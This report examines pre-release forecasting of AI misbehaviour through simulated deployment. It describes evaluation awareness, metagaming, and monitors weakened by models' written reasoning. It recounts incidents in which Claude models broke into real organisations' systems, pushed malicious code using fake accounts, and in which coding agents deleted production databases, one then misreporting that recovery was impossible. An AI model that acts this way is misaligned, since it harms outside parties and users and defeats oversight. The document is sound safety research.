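Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model produced extremist content on those prompts, so the method predicted no change at all three releases and was wrong each time. The simulation got all three right, but by a narrow margin. Judging by the published rates, it found one extremist response from GPT-5.2 and two from GPT-5.4. Excluding extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 predictions right and Challenging Prompts got 7.

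Restricting the comparison to large changes also favours the simulation. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. It is reasonable to care most about large changes, but a developer can't know before release which changes will be large. Only four of the 13 large changes were in the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation was right about all four, and Challenging Prompts about two.

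### How close were the rates?

To compare rates, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error,

max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures how many times too high or too low each forecast was, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of twice or half the actual rate scores 2. To avoid dividing by zero, it calculates each rate from K cases in N responses as (K + ½) / (N + 1). It reports a median error of 1.5× across the three releases. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

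The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
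| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for lying about tools was the clearest success. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted it almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, was much less accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, a fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Sampling error can't explain the miss, because the predicted rate corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 responses, while the actual rate would have produced about 70.

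Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates from the three releases, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some categories are always far more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

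The registered test used a different score, which penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of cases among N production responses. Lower is better. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). In other words, if neither method were really better, chance would give the simulation a result at least this good about two times in three. The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Without fabricated facts, it would have favoured the simulation.

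The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. The p-value was 0.006 with the April forecasts as registered and 0.13 with the March forecasts, the only ones made before release.

The results suggest that the simulation can detect some large changes, which the assumption of no change misses by definition. The simulation came closer than that assumption to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×. It came closer in only three of the nine that changed less, because it mostly adds its own errors when little has changed.

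### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

The method includes an audit because a list of known categories can't include a behaviour that first appears in the new model. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of GPT-5.1's simulated responses would have revealed it before release. They know of no other significant new form of misalignment in this traffic during the period, so the audit has been shown to work only once, in retrospect, on a fairly common behaviour. The simulation's later estimates of how often each behaviour would occur were least accurate for calculator hacking.

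An audit of 700,000 production conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new types of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any type with at least ten cases in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. On those assumptions, they could rule out new types that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. This limit is roughly seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because the audit may miss a type that occurs only a few times.

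OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At the shop's 100,000 tasks a day, a failure at that rate would happen about every other day. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations in which a rare failure is likely, then correcting for the extra sampling. If wrongful refunds occurred only in disputes over broken goods, and those were 1% of conversations, the shop could replay only those disputes and multiply the resulting rate by 0.01. With the same number of replays, it could detect failures 100 times rarer, but only if it already knew which conversations lead to them.

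### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from production, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by giving it openings from its own production conversations. For any category, the full error is the product of two ratios:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)].

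The first ratio on the right compares production with a simulation that uses the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the environment. The second compares simulations that differ only in the source of their openings. The effects of the environment and the openings can partly cancel out.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from that which serves ChatGPT's users, a difference they have since removed. They don't explain how this affected calculator hacking in particular, but the behaviour depends on the browser tool, so even a small difference in how the software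 presented that tool could have mattered.

Tools are also harder to reproduce than text, because web pages and files keep changing. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* writes that models suspect a test after events such as tool errors or someone editing a file they have already read. The commenter suggests that this is why models voiced such suspicions less often in simulation than in production. If so, the simulation contained too few of these disruptions, which is also why mock APIs are too easy.

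The source of the openings may have mattered less because consecutive GPT-5 models served much the same users. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a model gains new abilities. If the shop's agent started booking repairs, last month's chats would contain few requests for them. In a typical category, rates also varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during these periods. The researchers now think openings from the most recent weeks would have worked better than openings from the whole deployment.

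### Simulated tools for a coding agent

Environments are harder to reproduce for agents, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Rebuilding all of these files and services as they were is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that researchers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, choosing only tasks for which they had the complete code. GPT-5.5 was the candidate model, and GPT-5.4 played the tools with four aids:

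- **The original trajectory.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded reply, and it can adapt that reply for a similar call. This also reproduces outages, which matter because models often misbehave after unexpected tool failures.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy in a container and can run commands there if they don't need the network.
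- **A database of earlier tool calls and replies.** These come from other conversations and show what a particular tool usually returns.
- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look up current information but can't change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the opening of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

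The result applies to one judge, and a stronger one might notice more. The team had improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that generation, chose the simulated run 42% of the time. The candidate model had also changed, so the lower figure could reflect a better judge, a less convincing simulation or both.

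### Why a convincing run can still give a bad forecast

The judge compares individual runs, while a forecast depends on how often each kind of event occurs across all runs. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's payment calls time out in production, but the simulated provider never times out and otherwise matches production exactly. For tasks with one payment call, a judge who knew this could identify the real run only in the 0.5% of pairs where it contained a timeout, and would have to guess in the rest. The judge would mistake the simulated run for the real one 49.75% of the time, close to the 50% expected with a perfect simulator, even though the simulator could not reproduce any double refund caused by a timeout.

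A judge might identify simulated replies every time by an odd date format, even if the format doesn't affect what the agent does. A score near 50% can also mean that the judge isn't very good at telling simulated replies from real ones.

The aids help least when the new model departs from the recorded task, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge for the original trajectory. This is a problem because a new kind of misbehaviour often involves a call that the old model never made. Read-only access has a similar limit. In the shop example, the simulator could look up whether the provider had already paid a refund, but it would have to invent the provider's response to a new refund request.

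Comparing rates is a better test. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour matched those in the original traffic "just about, within error bars". This shows that the simulation can reproduce a model's behaviour when it has recordings of that model's runs. It is weaker evidence about a new model, which is likely to make tool calls that differ from those in the recordings.

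The GPT-5.6 system card comes closer to testing a forecast for agents. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reserves this level for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' real use then showed increases "of similar magnitude". But the card doesn't give figures for either increase, and some of the openings used in the simulation came from employees' use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast used some of the traffic it was supposed to predict.

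### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to use the method but has not repeated the full comparison done for GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warned that its chat estimates probably had "meaningful bias". The simulation showed more fabricated facts, but OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms. The details were removed to protect users' privacy, but this also made the conversations differ from those in production.

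The GPT-5.6 card was the natural place to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts, but by then OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check infeasible. It promised to make one possible in future cards. Improving a simulator makes it harder to keep a consistent record of its accuracy, unless the developer also keeps the old version running.

OpenAI now compares simulated results for two models to cancel out errors, which works only if the simulation distorts both models' behaviour in the same way. This method improves the original study's forecast for harassment. GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its actual rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. For non-violent crime, however, the same correction changes a good forecast of 12.0 to 8.0, further from the actual 11.4.

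OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this approach to 54,218 coding tasks by its employees. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. OpenAI presents the result as a sign of risk within the company rather than a direct measure of safety for customers, whose tasks differ. In 9.6% of the simulated runs, Astra mentioned being tested, far more often than the models in the original traffic did.

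Some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour that is harder to detect. The monitor that assigns the flags reads the model's written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warned in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that if later models showed much less undesirable behaviour, they might have learned to evade detection. It added that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Checking a forecast against production doesn't solve the problem if the same monitor labels both.

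### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final responses for 100,000 of these conversations.

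Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for those based on recent private conversations. This is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat chats were two to three years old. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common and which are rare. It is less useful for choosing between models, since the forecasts were right about which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

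Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Old conversations can also reveal a new model's peculiarities. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in production, even though the WildChat users had been talking to much older models.

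Evaluators outside the company usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the labelling model, the average error for deceptive and evasive behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because the final answer alone rarely shows that the model was uncertain.

WildChat is least useful for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agentic work, such as lying about tools. That is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6× across eight categories, which include those six. A few extreme ratios probably dominate the 37× figure, but a more careful statistical comparison also found significantly larger errors in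 the six categories.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may simply be measuring general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They had no production rates to check the results for other companies' models.

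The same obstacle prevents outside groups from fully replicating the work. They can repeat the simulation with public chats, but only the developer can measure what happened in production. A search of papers posted since June 2026 found no replication by another company. OpenAI could make its forecasts easier to check by registering each one before release, publishing the production rates a few weeks later and letting an outside group label a sample of the conversations under a confidentiality agreement. For coding agents, it has so far published forecasts but no table of later production rates to compare them with.

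## Models that recognise tests, or take real systems for tests

In OpenAI's simulated coding runs, GPT-6 Astra sometimes mentioned being tested, even though the runs began with employees' real requests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It can spoil a comparison with production even if the environment is otherwise accurate. If the agent takes a trivial difference in a mock's wording as a sign of a test, that conclusion can affect every later step.

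Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share s_t of test tasks and a share s_p of production tasks. It misbehaves at a rate of m₁ when it suspects a test and m₀ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, its misbehaviour rate in the test minus its rate in production is

(s_t − s_p) × (m₁ − m₀).

In an invented example, the shop's agent suspects a test in 99% of mock conversations and 5% of live ones. If it breaks the refund policy 1% of the time when suspicious and 4% of the time otherwise, its overall rate is 1.03% in the mock and 3.85% in production. But the agent might instead be more careful when it thinks real money is at stake. With the two rates swapped, it breaks the policy 3.97% of the time in the mock and 1.15% in production. Knowing that an agent recognises a test therefore doesn't tell developers whether its score overstates or understates how well it behaves in production.

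### Telling, saying and acting

A model may be able to identify a test when asked, without mentioning it unprompted or acting any differently. To measure whether GPT-5.2 could identify tests, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model each finished transcript and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. To measure what the model mentioned unprompted, they used monitors to search the written reasoning of the copy that did the task. The monitors looked for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee its behaviour.

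| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

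GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts from two private OpenAI benchmarks as tests. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The real traffic it mistook for tests mostly involved people informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

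In the reward-hacking transcripts, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test only 1.2% of the time, but a copy of the model identified every transcript as a test when it was given the full record and asked directly. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it didn't recognise one. However, the copy's answers show only that the transcripts contained enough clues, and the model doing the tasks may not have noticed them.

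Task type also confounds the comparison, because the real conversations were all chats while several of the tests were coding tasks. Real requests to a coding agent may look more like SWE-bench than chats do, so the 5.38% figure may be too low for agents.

Simulated deployment, in which a new model continues recorded conversations, gave results close to real use when the model was asked about testing, but it was less accurate for unprompted mentions of alignment tests. The percentages for unprompted mentions correspond to about 54 cases in real use and 21 in simulation. The samples were almost the same size, so the difference is too large to be chance.

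### How suspicion grows in training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit through the training of its o3 model. During one stage of reinforcement learning, which came before any safety training and included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the broader rise in metagaming, because in one test metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. OpenAI's explanation is that thinking about how a task is scored helps a model earn reward on many kinds of task.

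This reasoning can also affect behaviour. OpenAI reports that o3's recognition of alignment tests changed how often it misbehaved. In one transcript, the model considered running code despite instructions not to, reasoned that someone would see that it had, and decided to obey. Good behaviour of this kind would carry over to production only where the model expected to be watched.

A fall in such remarks is hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of that training stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

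The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, only 40 of every 1,000 test runs would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect an evaluation, and those 40 probably contain different scenarios from the rest. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

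Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. The company also looks for awareness that the model doesn't put into words. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models, according to cheema's 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

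The 43% and 96% figures are compatible, because they come from different tests and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That effect is m₁ − m₀ in the formula, and without it a 43% awareness score can't be turned into a corrected estimate of misbehaviour.

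### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

Models also mistake real systems for tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and reconsidered the causes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each exercise asked the model to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to access.

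Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that the internet around it was simulated. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model then entered a security company's database. An internal research model checked its surroundings, concluded that they were a sealed copy of the internet, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

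Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target company was real but assumed it was taking part in the exercise. Making the environment look more real would not have corrected this mistake, since the model had already identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise, without ever calling them simulated.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and accepted the models' stated belief that the targets were part of the exercise. It later decided that it had trusted what the models wrote too much. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the replies from the incident one at a time, they judged that 79% probably indicated a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the reply as real after only about 1% of its actions.

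Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, but some of the difference may arise because the separate copies saw each reply without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has some reason to read ambiguous evidence as simulated. That reason weakens as the evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 worked for hours without systematically testing its assumption.

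The model's written certainty also made a monitor less reliable. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A forecast that relies on such a monitor could therefore undercount misbehaviour that a model wrongly describes as harmless in its reasoning.

### What happened when the models had better evidence

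To find out whether the models' beliefs affected their actions, Anthropic went back to points in the recorded incidents, edited the evidence and let the models continue. In these experiments, another Claude model often simulated the tools, so nothing reached outside systems.

For the internal research model, Anthropic started from the point where the model had originally recognised that a company was real, and counted how often the model backed off within ten actions.

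| Change to the record | Backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Identifying details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the surroundings are simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that they are real | 100% |

This model's behaviour therefore changed completely only when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that it was not in a simulation. Given the 5.5% result, its restraint in the actual incident also seems to have been partly luck.

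Mythos 5 responded differently when Anthropic added stronger signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour didn't change, however, and it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, so measuring only what it said about its surroundings would have been misleading. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of continuations.

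Mythos 5's admissions also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of replies to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question described the reply as a private note.

Evidence about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than evidence of the company's age. The model acted against the company in about 69% of continuations from the unedited record, and in 67% after Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old. The percentages suggest a difference of one run in 48. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly limited to reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

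These edits have limits because the models continued from records that often already contained harmful actions, and earlier actions seem to make a model more likely to continue. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. The rates therefore describe a model that is already misbehaving and don't measure how likely it is to start.

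### Repeating the incidents in simulation

UK AISI deliberately enabled internet access for a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 in July. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

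Anthropic then built simulated exercises that shared features of these incidents and could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models reached that conclusion less often and were less likely to do harm after reaching it.

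Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in UK AISI's own simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is a reason not to dismiss the harmful runs as role-play. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 also justified its actions as part of a simulation when its surroundings were real.

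Good behaviour is no easier to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed the evaluation. A model that notices signs of a test may become reckless because it decides nothing is real, or careful because it decides its conduct is being judged. A single figure for evaluation awareness combines these two reactions, although they push the score in opposite directions.

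### Training where nothing has consequences

Anthropic suggests that training may be one reason models take real systems for tests. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is uncertain. The company found training episodes in which models excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website was fake. In one, Mythos 5 had no payment card for a ticket purchase, so it used a colleague's and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox.

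Such cases made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. They were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution because of mistakes in the environment. Within those tasks, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, so the rewards don't seem to have reinforced the habit. Opus 5's late rate was higher, at 0.21%, yet it did far less harm in the simulated exercises. The link between consequence-free training and the incidents is therefore plausible but unproven. Testing it would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalising harmful side effects in only one.

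More lifelike simulations make tests harder to recognise, but they could also make models more likely to mistake real systems for tests, because they remove clues that distinguish the two. Suppose 90% of real systems and 30% of training environments have a valid security certificate. Seeing one then triples the odds that a system is real. If developers improve their simulations until 90% of them have one, the certificate no longer helps the model tell the two apart. A safer aim is an agent that respects permissions whether or not its surroundings are real.

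Anthropic has some evidence that training can help with this. It modified ordinary tasks so that a legitimate obstacle made them impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It had left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the version trained without them more usable, and now considers that a mistake. It later trained a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training on more of these and similar tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The evaluation was simulated, so it doesn't show how much the training would help on real systems.

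An agent also needs a working way to stop. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its original target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task after accidentally making the target unreachable, but a configuration error had disabled the command. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run in which it entered other people's systems.

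In its mock, the shop could deduct points for every duplicate or unauthorised refund, even if a later reset restores the money, and include cases where the agent should hand the customer over to an employee. It should also state which accounts the agent may use, and block outside connections instead of only telling the agent there are none.

### When production arouses the same suspicion

Some suspicion of testing may be unavoidable, but it need not distort a forecast if it is equally common in deployment. In the formula, if s_t equals s_p, the difference between the test and production is zero, however strongly suspicion affects the model. The difference is also zero if m₁ equals m₀. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, which says the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

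For chat, GPT-5.2's figures partly support this argument. When asked, the model identified 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests, so test recognition should distort a forecast from simulated deployment very little. The argument fails for the conventional tests, because the model could identify at least 98.9% of them as tests. It also looks weak for coding agents, since GPT-6 Astra mentioned testing far more often in simulated runs than earlier models did in the original traffic.

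The same average rate of suspicion in the mock and production isn't enough either, because suspicion must arise in the same kinds of task. Suppose the shop's agent suspects a test in 5% of conversations in both, but these are refund disputes in the mock and idle questions in production. The mock then shows how the agent handles disputes when it suspects a test, while live customers with disputes deal with an agent that doesn't suspect one.

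An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can still cause harm in deployment, even if a perfect match makes the forecast accurate. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations. At the shop's 100,000 tasks a day, the same rate would mean about 18 tasks a day in which the agent wrote that it was being tested. If the agent concluded, as Mythos 5 did, that nothing around it was real, the shop would still have to pay any refunds the agent issued.

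## Reports from deployed agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's tests missed unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The behaviour appeared during limited, monitored internal use. The model sometimes kept trying until it got around restrictions, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added safeguards before restoring limited access.

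Task length was probably one reason for the miss. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of trying to get around a restriction, and the hours are independent, a one-hour test would catch an attempt 1% of the time, but 38% of 48-hour runs would include at least one. The risk in long runs could be even higher, because OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in them.

OpenAI reports that improving the model on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in use, so the direction of change carried over, but it gives no figures. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a run, so it is unclear how much the new tests contributed. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed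 to be minor. However, a replay of known incidents can't show how well the safeguards handle new ones. OpenAI concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that developers also need monitoring and a way to pause or roll back a model. This is hard to dispute, though longer tests might have caught some of these failures before anyone used the model.

### Deleted databases

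A test copy of a live system protects that system only if the two are separate. In several incidents, the separation was missing or incomplete, and a coding agent deleted live data.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform that hosts apps and supplies an agent to write them. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that the app's database was also on Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted this live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. According to the engineer Vanlightly, he tried the platform's rollback anyway and got his data back.

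The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands, so the data was safe only as long as the agent obeyed. A mock environment could easily have reproduced this situation with a database, a delete command and an instruction to change nothing. The false statement about the rollback is harder to catch, because the agent has no chance to repair the damage if the test ends with the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

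The second case dates from February 2026, when the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description and records in a state file what it has built. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, explains that the state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to build everything again.

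Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to his new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of a course platform. It then said that deleting them through Terraform would be cleaner. The Terraform command deleted the platform's servers, its database with two and a half years of coursework, and every backup that Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff found another backup and restored it 24 hours later.

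Grigorev had put the new website into the same Terraform set-up as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised against it. An ordinary mock would have left out both this shared set-up and the way backups are deleted along with a database. Even an exact copy of the cloud account would not have reproduced the cause unless it also included Grigorev's two computers, because nothing was wrong with the account itself.

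In April 2026, an agent working in a test environment deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had encountered a credential mismatch there. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that it then used an access token with broad permissions to send a single delete request to Railway, the hosting provider. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The request deleted both, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped to restore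 data.

Staging, a kind of production-mirrored environment, protects production only if staging credentials don't work in production. To reproduce a failure in which they do work, a mock would need a second, "live" database, a token that reaches it and a rule that deducts points for touching it. In a mock with one database and one invented token, the agent can't damage anything outside the task.

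Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test one and erased it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In what appears to be the same case, *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026) describes a developer who gave an agent broad access and told it to run whatever commands it needed. The agent made a mistake similar to that of the models that took real systems for part of a cybersecurity exercise, but it was doing ordinary work. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes another developer who asked for one new field and lost 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production.

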